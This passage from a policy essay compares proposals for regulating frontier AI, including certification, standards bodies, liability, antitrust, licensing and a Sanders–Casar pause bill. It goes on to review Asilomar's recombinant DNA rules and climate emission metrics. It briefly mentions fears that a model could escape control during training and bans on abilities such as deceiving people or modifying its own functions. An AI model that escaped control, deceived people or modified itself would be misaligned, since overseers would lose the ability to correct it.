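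Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. A government agency, or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government, would test frontier models. The government could then block or reverse a release, which is the strongest power in any of the proposals.

Aviation safety depends on more than certificates. A separate agency investigates crashes, and on international flights an airline must compensate injured passengers up to a set limit even if it did nothing wrong. Amodei asks for prompt incident reports but for neither of these. Aircraft designs also change slowly, whereas developers update AI models often. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a certificate issued at one moment fails for systems that change between measurements. Outsourcing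 the tests has risks too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Hassabis prefers a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by the securities industry, that polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains. The AI body would decide which models count as frontier and test them up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Industry would pay for its expert staff and computing power, which suits an administration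 that does not want to run a licensing regime.

FINRA's record gives reason for caution about such funding. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that a former FINRA enforcement chief considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that advises securities litigators had found at least 13 candidates. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid for their own ratings.

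The analogy also leaves out much of what gives FINRA its authority. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join it, their brokers have to pass exams, and customers can bring claims through its arbitration service. Hassabis's body would start with voluntary membership and have no equivalent arbitration service. Kahn reports that Bengio understands the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wants a precise route to compulsory rules and independent audits.

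Altman's best-known comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but SiliconANGLE reports that he also cites aviation rules and financial standards. He proposes a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give countries and companies access to the technology if they follow the rules. Similarly, countries in the IAEA accept inspections in return for help with nuclear power.

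Inspection has become a less prominent part of the analogy. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wanted an international authority able to inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. The 2026 proposal emphasises standards and access. When company heads discussed such a forum with G7 leaders in June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened it to the Financial Stability Board (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*). That board's members have no legal duty to adopt its standards. The evaluator in the domestic plan OpenAI published the same month cannot block a release either, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

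Inspecting AI would also be harder than inspecting nuclear sites. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and outsiders see little of what happens in a data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) therefore proposes an international agency based on computing power, which is easier to count. The agency would harmonise and monitor national rules.

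All of these regulators would examine models. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear, while jobs, privacy and inequality "go unexamined". They would reserve seats for public interest groups and protect funding for assessments of people's rights. The regulator would then examine a wider range of issues, but it would still mostly run assessments.

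### What policy documents recommend

Others who propose ways to reduce AI risk share company heads' preference for tests. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 widely discussed documents, including SB 1047 and a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, and sorted 815 of them into 23 categories. The largest category was testing and auditing, with 127 measures, followed by risk management, with 125. Only eight measures dealt with conflicts of interest. There is no category for liability, antitrust, licensing or public ownership.

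Some categories are missing partly because most of the documents advise companies that develop or deploy advanced models, and a company cannot impose strict liability on itself or break itself up. Two long government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, so the totals largely reflect what their drafters chose to list. A measure can also be included without having its own category. Plans to redistribute windfall profits, for example, are in the conflict-of-interest category. The study is good evidence of what the literature on managing AI risk tells developers to do, but weaker evidence of what lawmakers have considered.

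In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed reports by official AI committees in 18 American states. The committees recommended teaching people about AI, assessing risks, keeping humans involved in decisions and being open about how systems work. The option of slowing or refusing AI was "largely absent". New Jersey's committee wrote that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay", and Vermont's advised against new state regulation of AI for now.

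Economic ambition is a more likely cause of this omission than warnings of catastrophe. Eleven of the committees set out to help their state's economy benefit from AI, while none of the 18 reports mentioned AI that pursues its own goals, and few mentioned weapons or cyberattacks. The choice of advisers may also have mattered. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. But a state that wants to adopt AI will naturally consult the companies that sell it, so the choice of advisers may be as much a result of the committee's outlook as a cause of it. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, before the hacking incidents of 2026, and one researcher applied the final codes to all of them.

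### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its product or activity causes even if it was careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard saves $20 million in expected damages, so a developer liable for accidents will buy it without a regulator's order.

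The best argument for liability is that nobody has to list the dangers in advance. Anyone who can prove harm can sue, whether it came from a pathogen, a miscalculated pressure in a chemical plant or a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal user. Of these, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only the pathogen.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a $100 million safeguard cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But a company that could pay at most $50 billion would save only $50 million in expected damages, so it would lose money by buying the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could help, but no insurer could cover the whole loss. Victims may also struggle to prove which model harmed them, especially after others have modified it.

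In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, a milder measure than strict liability. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

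The EU's revised Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury and damage to property, but not discrimination or the loss of a job to automation. The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so claimants rely mainly on state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot that she blamed for her son's suicide.

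### Antitrust

Besides challenging mergers, antitrust enforcers can ask a court to forbid exclusive contracts or break up a monopoly. These remedies could address the fear that a few companies will control AI. In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, a US federal judge barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app.

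More competition could worsen the race that Hassabis warns about. If a court split a leading laboratory in two, each half might race harder than the original company did. Antitrust law can also hinder rivals that try to slow down together.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 raises this problem. On 12 September, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing its progress. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they trace the alleged coordination to the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July.

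According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint". They do not object to a company that slows down on its own, or to companies that ask Congress or the White House for rules. Their lead lawyer also fears that AI could escape human control, but thinks private agreements between profit-seeking companies make that more likely.

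The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and a public essay with three approving replies may not be enough. Amodei foresaw this difficulty and wrote that the government could mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, call the companies' plans for a shared standards body "cartelization", suggest that the cost of developing AI may be the real reason for wanting a slowdown, and ask why Congress is panicking when it could use existing laws. A company short of money would welcome a pause in competition. The safety concern could still be valid, but this possible motive is a good reason for a public authority to set the terms of any slowdown.

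### Licensing

Amodei's proposal would let a company release a model once outsiders had tested it, unless the government stepped in. A licensing system would instead make the company wait for approval, and a strict system could require approval before training began. Belfield lists such pre-approvals among the possible next steps for national regulation.

Requiring developers to show that a model is safe enough is attractive mainly because an uncertain test result then delays the release. Migineishvili and colleagues describe a stronger version, the precautionary principle, under which those promoting a technology must show that its benefits justify its spread. Because today's biology tests give ambiguous results, who bears the burden of proof could decide whether a model is released at all.

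The usual objection to licences is that they protect large companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated approval process, while a start-up would have to hire them. Approval can also be slow. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system, and frontier models go out of date within months. He adds that when Anthropic set itself fixed safety requirements, it could spend nearly all its effort on unimportant ones and miss larger risks.

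Licensing is probably the closest of the missing controls to adoption in the United States, though the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected it. Federal review before release was still voluntary in September, when OpenAI submitted its Astra model (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed at the time that the government had shown it could stop a model but had not settled who should decide or on what evidence. A licensing law would at least have to specify both.

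### Worker and community consent

Consent gives the people who will live or work with a system a veto, or at least a right to bargain. In Germany, an elected works council has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance. American workers mostly have such rights only if a union has negotiated them. Residents can sometimes stop a data centre through local planning rules, but these rarely give them a say over the models that run there.

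Affected people know things that a test cannot measure. A nurse can tell an employer that a scheduling system leaves a ward short-staffed at night, and a town can judge whether new jobs are worth the strain on its water supply. Compensating people is also different from getting their consent. Amodei's wage insurance would help a clerk after her employer had replaced her, but it would give her no say in the decision to replace her.

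Local vetoes are a poor way to control dangers that spread. If one town refuses a data centre, the developer can build it elsewhere and train the same model, and people far away would still face any cyberattack the model made possible. Workers might also block a system that would benefit patients or customers. These are reasons to limit a veto to local effects, where the people who hold it also bear most of the harm.

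Official bodies often endorse participation without offering a veto. Wisconsin's AI committee wanted workers to "have a seat at the table", but Migineishvili and colleagues found that labour and community groups appeared on fewer of the state panels than industry and government did. In Congress, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres until safeguards ensure that workers share in the gains and that the centres do not raise electricity prices or harm communities (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). These federal safeguards would protect communities, but would not necessarily let a town's residents refuse a data centre.

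Amodei sees public hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic anxiety, and thinks AI companies should absorb any rise in electricity prices. But many people do object to the centres' physical effects. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) cites a poll in which 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

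### Public ownership

Regulators set limits on what a company may do, but a large shareholder can also influence its goals. On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. According to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026), a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion would hold the shares and pay annual dividends, and an independent seven-member commission would manage the fund and hold the voting shares. A 3 percent annual payout would give each American a little over $600 a year.

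In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth it generates. Unlike income support, public ownership would not require anyone to prove that AI caused a particular layoff, because everyone would gain as the companies' value rose.

Because the public would own shares in the companies, it would lose money whenever a safety rule reduced their value. A government that depended on the dividends might regulate less strictly, although the commissioners could also use their votes to demand more caution. Giving seven commissioners a large block of votes in every leading AI company would itself concentrate power. Investors would probably challenge the tax in court and might put less money into new companies that could become subject to it. The bill has not become law.

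### A pause

A pause stops work above some level of capability until a condition is met. It is the most direct answer to the fear that developers will build systems they cannot control, because testing a finished model may come too late if the model can escape during training. Sanders announced a bill for a pause on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon's post. The announcement made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

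Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The bill therefore includes a licensing system as well as a pause. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

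*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Today's best models already match people at many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that the permanent ban covers products now on sale, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons, deceiving people or modifying their own functions. Most of these abilities already appear in company safety frameworks. A developer that finds one would usually add safeguards under its framework, whereas the bill would forbid the system.

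The bill's sponsors and company heads therefore describe the danger in much the same way. People who issue public warnings do not control which remedies others use those warnings to support. In another bill text, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Musk and Hassabis in support of regulation and "reasonable pauses". According to that text, Hassabis would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would stop too.

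Hassabis's condition is also the main objection to the bill. Each developer would be safer if all of them slowed down, but one that stops alone falls behind. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. A law could bind every American company, and it would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves. However, it could not bind Chinese developers. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would not depend on either.

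Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight of AI, and the day before the bill's release he told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

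## How scientists defined the hazards of genetic engineering

Supporters of an AI pause have a precedent in molecular biology. In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The eleven described the danger as altered organisms escaping from laboratories and spreading disease, and American rules soon treated escape as the main hazard of genetic engineering.

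### The 1974 letter

Alarm about genetic engineering began with an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was planning. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz told a summer course that she intended to put genes from a monkey virus, SV40, into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

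Other people were already asking broader questions. Mertz had taken a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that covered eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Later that summer, students in Sicily argued about Berg's plans until midnight. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes the journalist John Lear, who wrote that the students kept returning to ethics while Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. Cobb finds two errors in what Lear wrote about another guest, so the details may be unreliable.

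In 1973 participants at a scientific conference heard that researchers could now splice together DNA of different origins, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The academy put Berg in charge of a planning group and so, in the words of Time's *Doomsday*, "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists". Berg chose the group's other members himself.

The letter that followed, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories reasoned that *E. coli* exchanges genes with other gut bacteria, so new DNA might spread among people,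 animals and plants. They acknowledged that no one had demonstrated this risk. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists".

Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, the letter gave a cause and a remedy as well as a problem. It also proposed who should work out the details.

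### Who went to Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg drew up the final invitation list, which had about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson later ran the NIH and issued its guidelines, so he was not a neutral historian. His list of participants includes a few people from companies such as General Electric and the drug maker Searle. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, the lawyer Harold Green counts himself among only five non-scientists the organisers invited.

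The meeting lacked some relevant expertise. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend, and Cobb thinks he would have improved the discussion of those weapons. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the lack of ecologists.

The agenda was also narrow. Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut write in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that the organisers explicitly excluded biosecurity and ethics. The participants also did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), says that human genetic intervention was excluded too and describes the focus as "on the means, not the ends". On the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People,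 a left-wing group of scientists, which demanded public participation in the decisions, but they did not formally discuss it.

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had opened the meeting by warning participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening, a lawyer on a panel described the lawsuits that an accident might bring and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the scientists' research. According to Fredrickson, the panel made them more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

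### Hazard as escape

The final version of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lets most research resume, on the main condition that researchers match the strength of containment to an experiment's estimated risk.

| Risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
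| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that draws air inwards; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to health or ecosystems | Air locks, showers and treatment of all waste |
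| Too dangerous for now | Using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins; growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make harmful products | Deferral |

Berg and colleagues wrote that serious problems might eventually arise from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. For these they proposed more research.

The NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, which relied on strains unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that most of the committee's members were biomedical researchers.

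This case meets the four tests of influence more clearly than any of the AI laws. The scientists' framing came first, their containment scheme reappears in the guidelines, and the committee adopted their text within a day. Independent evidence is a weak rival explanation because there was little of it. Berg and the NIH biochemist Maxine Singer, another organiser, later conceded that the conference had few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgement.

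Under the guidelines, a hazard was mainly an organism that might escape from the laboratory. A researcher could follow every containment rule while developing a weapon or a way to alter human embryos, or while seeking a patent that would give one company control of a medicine.

### The dispute in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, learned of the dispute from a newspaper article. He asked at public hearings why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Scheffler argues that Vellucci and his allies turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health, over which cities had broad legal powers.

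The Cambridge city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board. Its members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy who became one of Asilomar's best-known critics. In January 1977 the board recommended letting research continue under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The city then banned P4 work and set up a committee to oversee the universities. David Baltimore complained to MIT that the city prohibited research the NIH would have allowed.

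The board changed who made the decision more than it changed the meaning of hazard. The council had asked about public health, and the board's members concentrated on the risk to people who lived near the laboratories. They wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were "beyond the scope of our charge". Having non-scientists on the panel therefore did not bring back the questions that Asilomar had excluded.

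Local control did not drive the new industry away, either. Biogen, a biotechnology company, considered other cities in 1980 but chose Cambridge, partly because the political fight there was over and the rules were clear. In 1982, the company was negotiating permission for a plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale when a technician poured five gallons of modified *E. coli* down a sink. Biogen's president had to sample water from the sewers, but the company still got its plant. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA.

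### Why Congress passed no law

The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, but this gave it no power over companies that did not take its money. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy, who complained that the Asilomar scientists had made public policy "in private", sponsored a bill to put a national commission in charge of the research, including research by companies. Scientists lobbied against the bill, and Kennedy withdrew his support that September. Other bills also failed.

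New evidence had weakened the case for legislation. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules starting at the end of 1978.

The historian Susan Wright doubts that evidence explains why the rules were relaxed. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that researchers and companies wanted freedom to compete, and that the experts firmly agreed only on whether this weakened strain could start an epidemic. They agreed less about other risks, such as those to laboratory workers. Her argument is a good reason not to treat the Falmouth conclusion as settling every safety question. But the rules mainly guarded against epidemics, so evidence that one was unlikely was also a legitimate reason to relax them.

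### A deliberate omission

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, call the scientists' choice of agenda "deliberate", in reply to some critics who write as if the wider issues had been overlooked. The scientists had too little time at Asilomar, and they thought it premature to discuss speculative, distant applications. Safety was urgent because laboratories were about to do the experiments. The meeting struggled to agree on grades of containment in three and a half days, so it would probably not have settled the ethics of altering human beings as well.

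Berg and Singer also point out that scientists had carried out millions of experiments in twenty years and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health from the technology. Congress had passed no restrictive law, officials had relaxed the rules as knowledge grew, and most experiments no longer needed regulation.

This excellent safety record suggests that the danger the scientists chose to discuss was small, and perhaps that precautions helped to keep it small, but it doesn't show that they were right to leave the other subjects out. Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge the conference by what happened later, since nobody there could have known. That argument would excuse the scientists for overestimating the risk of escape, but it would also rule out the safety record as evidence in their favour.

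Jasanoff and her co-authors object more to scientists' control over which questions are asked than to their caution. They argue that scientists narrow a debate to the risks they know best and then treat public dissent as ignorance. According to Yi, Krimsky and Hurlbut have made similar criticisms in their own books. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation more than its particular rules. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) similarly describes the conference as a performance of responsibility, in which scientists announced their own restraint before anyone could impose it.

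Some omissions mattered more than others. Governments were already dealing with biological weapons elsewhere. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. British officials gave much the same reason in 2023 for leaving some AI issues to existing forums. However, the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union was secretly starting a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The danger was therefore real, although a discussion among biologists in California is unlikely to have stopped it.

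The scientists had less reason to treat commercial control as a remote issue. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, four months after the letter and three months before the conference. The inventors were Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter, and Yi writes that Berg knew of the application. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control the technology safely, but Yi finds little evidence that this worked. In the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the containment rules.

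Participants still disagreed about the 1975 meeting half a century later. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that at an anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts of it: a model of ethical self-government, a needless disruption of good science, and an elite's attempt to avoid oversight. Berg himself was unsure for a time. Distillations recounts that when asked in 1977 whether he would raise the alarm again, he replied that it had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to do it over.

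### Two ways to regulate the same plant

The scientists' definition does not seem to have fixed the categories for good. American and European law diverged when companies wanted to take modified organisms out of the laboratory, even though both had begun with similar scientific advice. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that European biologists took part in Asilomar and that their own organisation, EMBO, helped to shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

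In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws, without a new law for the process. Regulators would ask whether a modified maize plant was safe to eat or could become a pest, much as they would for any other plant. In 1990 the European Community adopted two directives, one on the contained use of genetically modified organisms and one on their deliberate release. Both apply to organisms because of how they were made. If two rapeseed plants tolerate the same herbicide, one through ordinary crossing and the other through an inserted gene, only the second needs authorisation as a genetically modified organism.

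The contrast is less clear in practice. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that American agencies still set stricter requirements for plants made with recombinant DNA than for conventionally bred ones, which might contain unknown genetic changes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the rules on genetically modified organisms covered newer methods of gene editing, but in 2023 the European Commission proposed treating some gene-edited plants much like conventional ones.

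Jasanoff and colleagues interpret the long fight over modified crops, with its boycotts, destroyed test plots and trade disputes, as the public reopening subjects that Asilomar had excluded. Farmers and consumers did raise ownership, biodiversity and food security, none of which a containment level could address. Still, a broader conference in 1975 probably would not have prevented the fight. European consumers and American seed companies had conflicting interests, and more discussion might only have revealed the conflict sooner.

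### Heritable gene editing

The question of altering human beings had returned by 1982, when a US presidential commission published *Splicing Life*. The report distinguished changes to a patient's body cells from changes to the germline, the cells that pass genes to children. *Governing with public engagement* describes this distinction as an early policy boundary based on both social and technical considerations. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that scientists should not even consider germline changes without indisputable medical benefit and complete safety.

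CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes, made the issue urgent. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome, and the American academies of science and medicine then announced an international summit. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut wrote their essay that year to warn the academies against using Asilomar as the model. They wanted people outside science to help choose the questions, and to keep open the option of refusing a technology. They cited Germany, where a large minority of the national ethics council recommended in 2011 that the country forbid genetic testing of embryos before implantation.

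The summit's organisers partly accepted this. In December 2015 they concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. No level of containment could satisfy the second condition. That month Congress also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create embryos with heritable changes.

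Neither step stopped the researcher He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison the next year. The 1974 moratorium had worked among a small number of laboratories whose leaders mostly knew one another, but by 2018 many more people had the tools to edit genes.

The anniversary conference in 2025 brought together 300 people from six continents, twice as many as in 1975. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, an article on the event in the Los Angeles Review of Books, warns that states or other groups could use AI to help turn new biotechnologies into weapons.

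### How close the parallel with AI is

Genetic engineering most resembles AI in who judged the danger. The biologists at Asilomar assessed their own experiments, as AI developers do when they decide in their safety frameworks which capabilities to test for. Climate scientists who advise governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, do not usually build power stations. Both the biologists and the AI developers knew their technology better than any official did, and both gave priority to dangers they could manage with techniques they already had. AI researchers have also deliberately invoked the precedent. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, held a conference at Asilomar and named its AI principles after the place.

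The scientists at Asilomar set weapons aside, while AI developers put them near the top of their lists of risks. Both groups gave little attention to who would own the technology.

The biggest difference between this case and AI is money. Most of the scientists who signed the 1974 letter worked at universities on public grants, and no biotechnology company yet depended on recombinant DNA, though commercial interests arrived within months, as the Stanford patent shows. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already competing to sell or deploy AI models when they wrote their frameworks. A biologist who observed the moratorium risked losing credit for a discovery, while an AI company that stops alone risks losing its customers and investors. No public agency funds enough of the AI industry's work to make that company's rivals stop too.

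## How metrics, targets and models narrowed climate policy

Climate scientists have influenced policy largely through technical choices that few outsiders noticed at the time. Small groups of experts worked out how to add different greenhouse gases together, proposed a limit on warming, and built models of how governments could stay within it. These choices gave negotiators a common unit and a goal, but also favoured some remedies over others.

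Officials wanted these tools, so the experts did not simply impose them. Shackley and Wynne (1995), in *Global Climate Change*, call the relationship between modellers and policymakers "mutual construction". Modellers built ever larger global models partly because they believed policymakers needed long-range predictions. Policymakers planned around such predictions partly because modellers seemed able to supply them.

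### One tonne of methane

A treaty that sets one target for several gases needs a way to add them up. The usual method uses each gas's global warming potential, which is the heat one tonne of the gas traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat one tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Multiplying tonnes of the gas by this number gives tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The current values come from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. For one tonne of methane from fossil fuels, the IPCC gives:

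- over 20 years, 1 × 82.5 = 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent
- over 100 years, 1 × 29.8 = 29.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent

The values for methane from other sources, such as cattle, are slightly lower, at 79.7 and 27.0. This methane also turns into carbon dioxide, but plants had only recently taken that carbon out of the air.

The two results differ because methane breaks down quickly. Its average lifetime in the atmosphere is 11.8 years, so if it decays at a steady rate, about 82 percent of its direct heating (1 − e^(−20/11.8)) happens in the first 20 years. Much of the carbon dioxide is still trapping heat after a century. Extending the period from 20 years to 100 therefore adds little to methane's side of the ratio and a lot to carbon dioxide's.

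Suppose a government can afford either to stop a pipeline from leaking one tonne of methane or to prevent a power station from emitting 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It should fix the pipeline if it uses methane's 20-year global warming potential, but cut the power station's emissions if it uses the 100-year value. Physicists can calculate how much warming each choice prevents and when, but physics can't determine how much weight to give the 2040s compared with the next century.

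In its first assessment in 1990, the IPCC published global warming potentials for 20, 100 and 500 years and described them as candidates for discussion with no special significance. The negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol chose the 100-year values from the second assessment, in which methane counted as 21, as the table *Global Warming Potentials (GWP)* shows. Methane's value has changed with each assessment because of new physics and chemistry and rising concentrations of the gases. Collins and Frame (2021), in *Emission metrics in WG I*, point out that all the changes they list fall within the very large range of uncertainty, which is plus or minus 11 for the current value for fossil methane.

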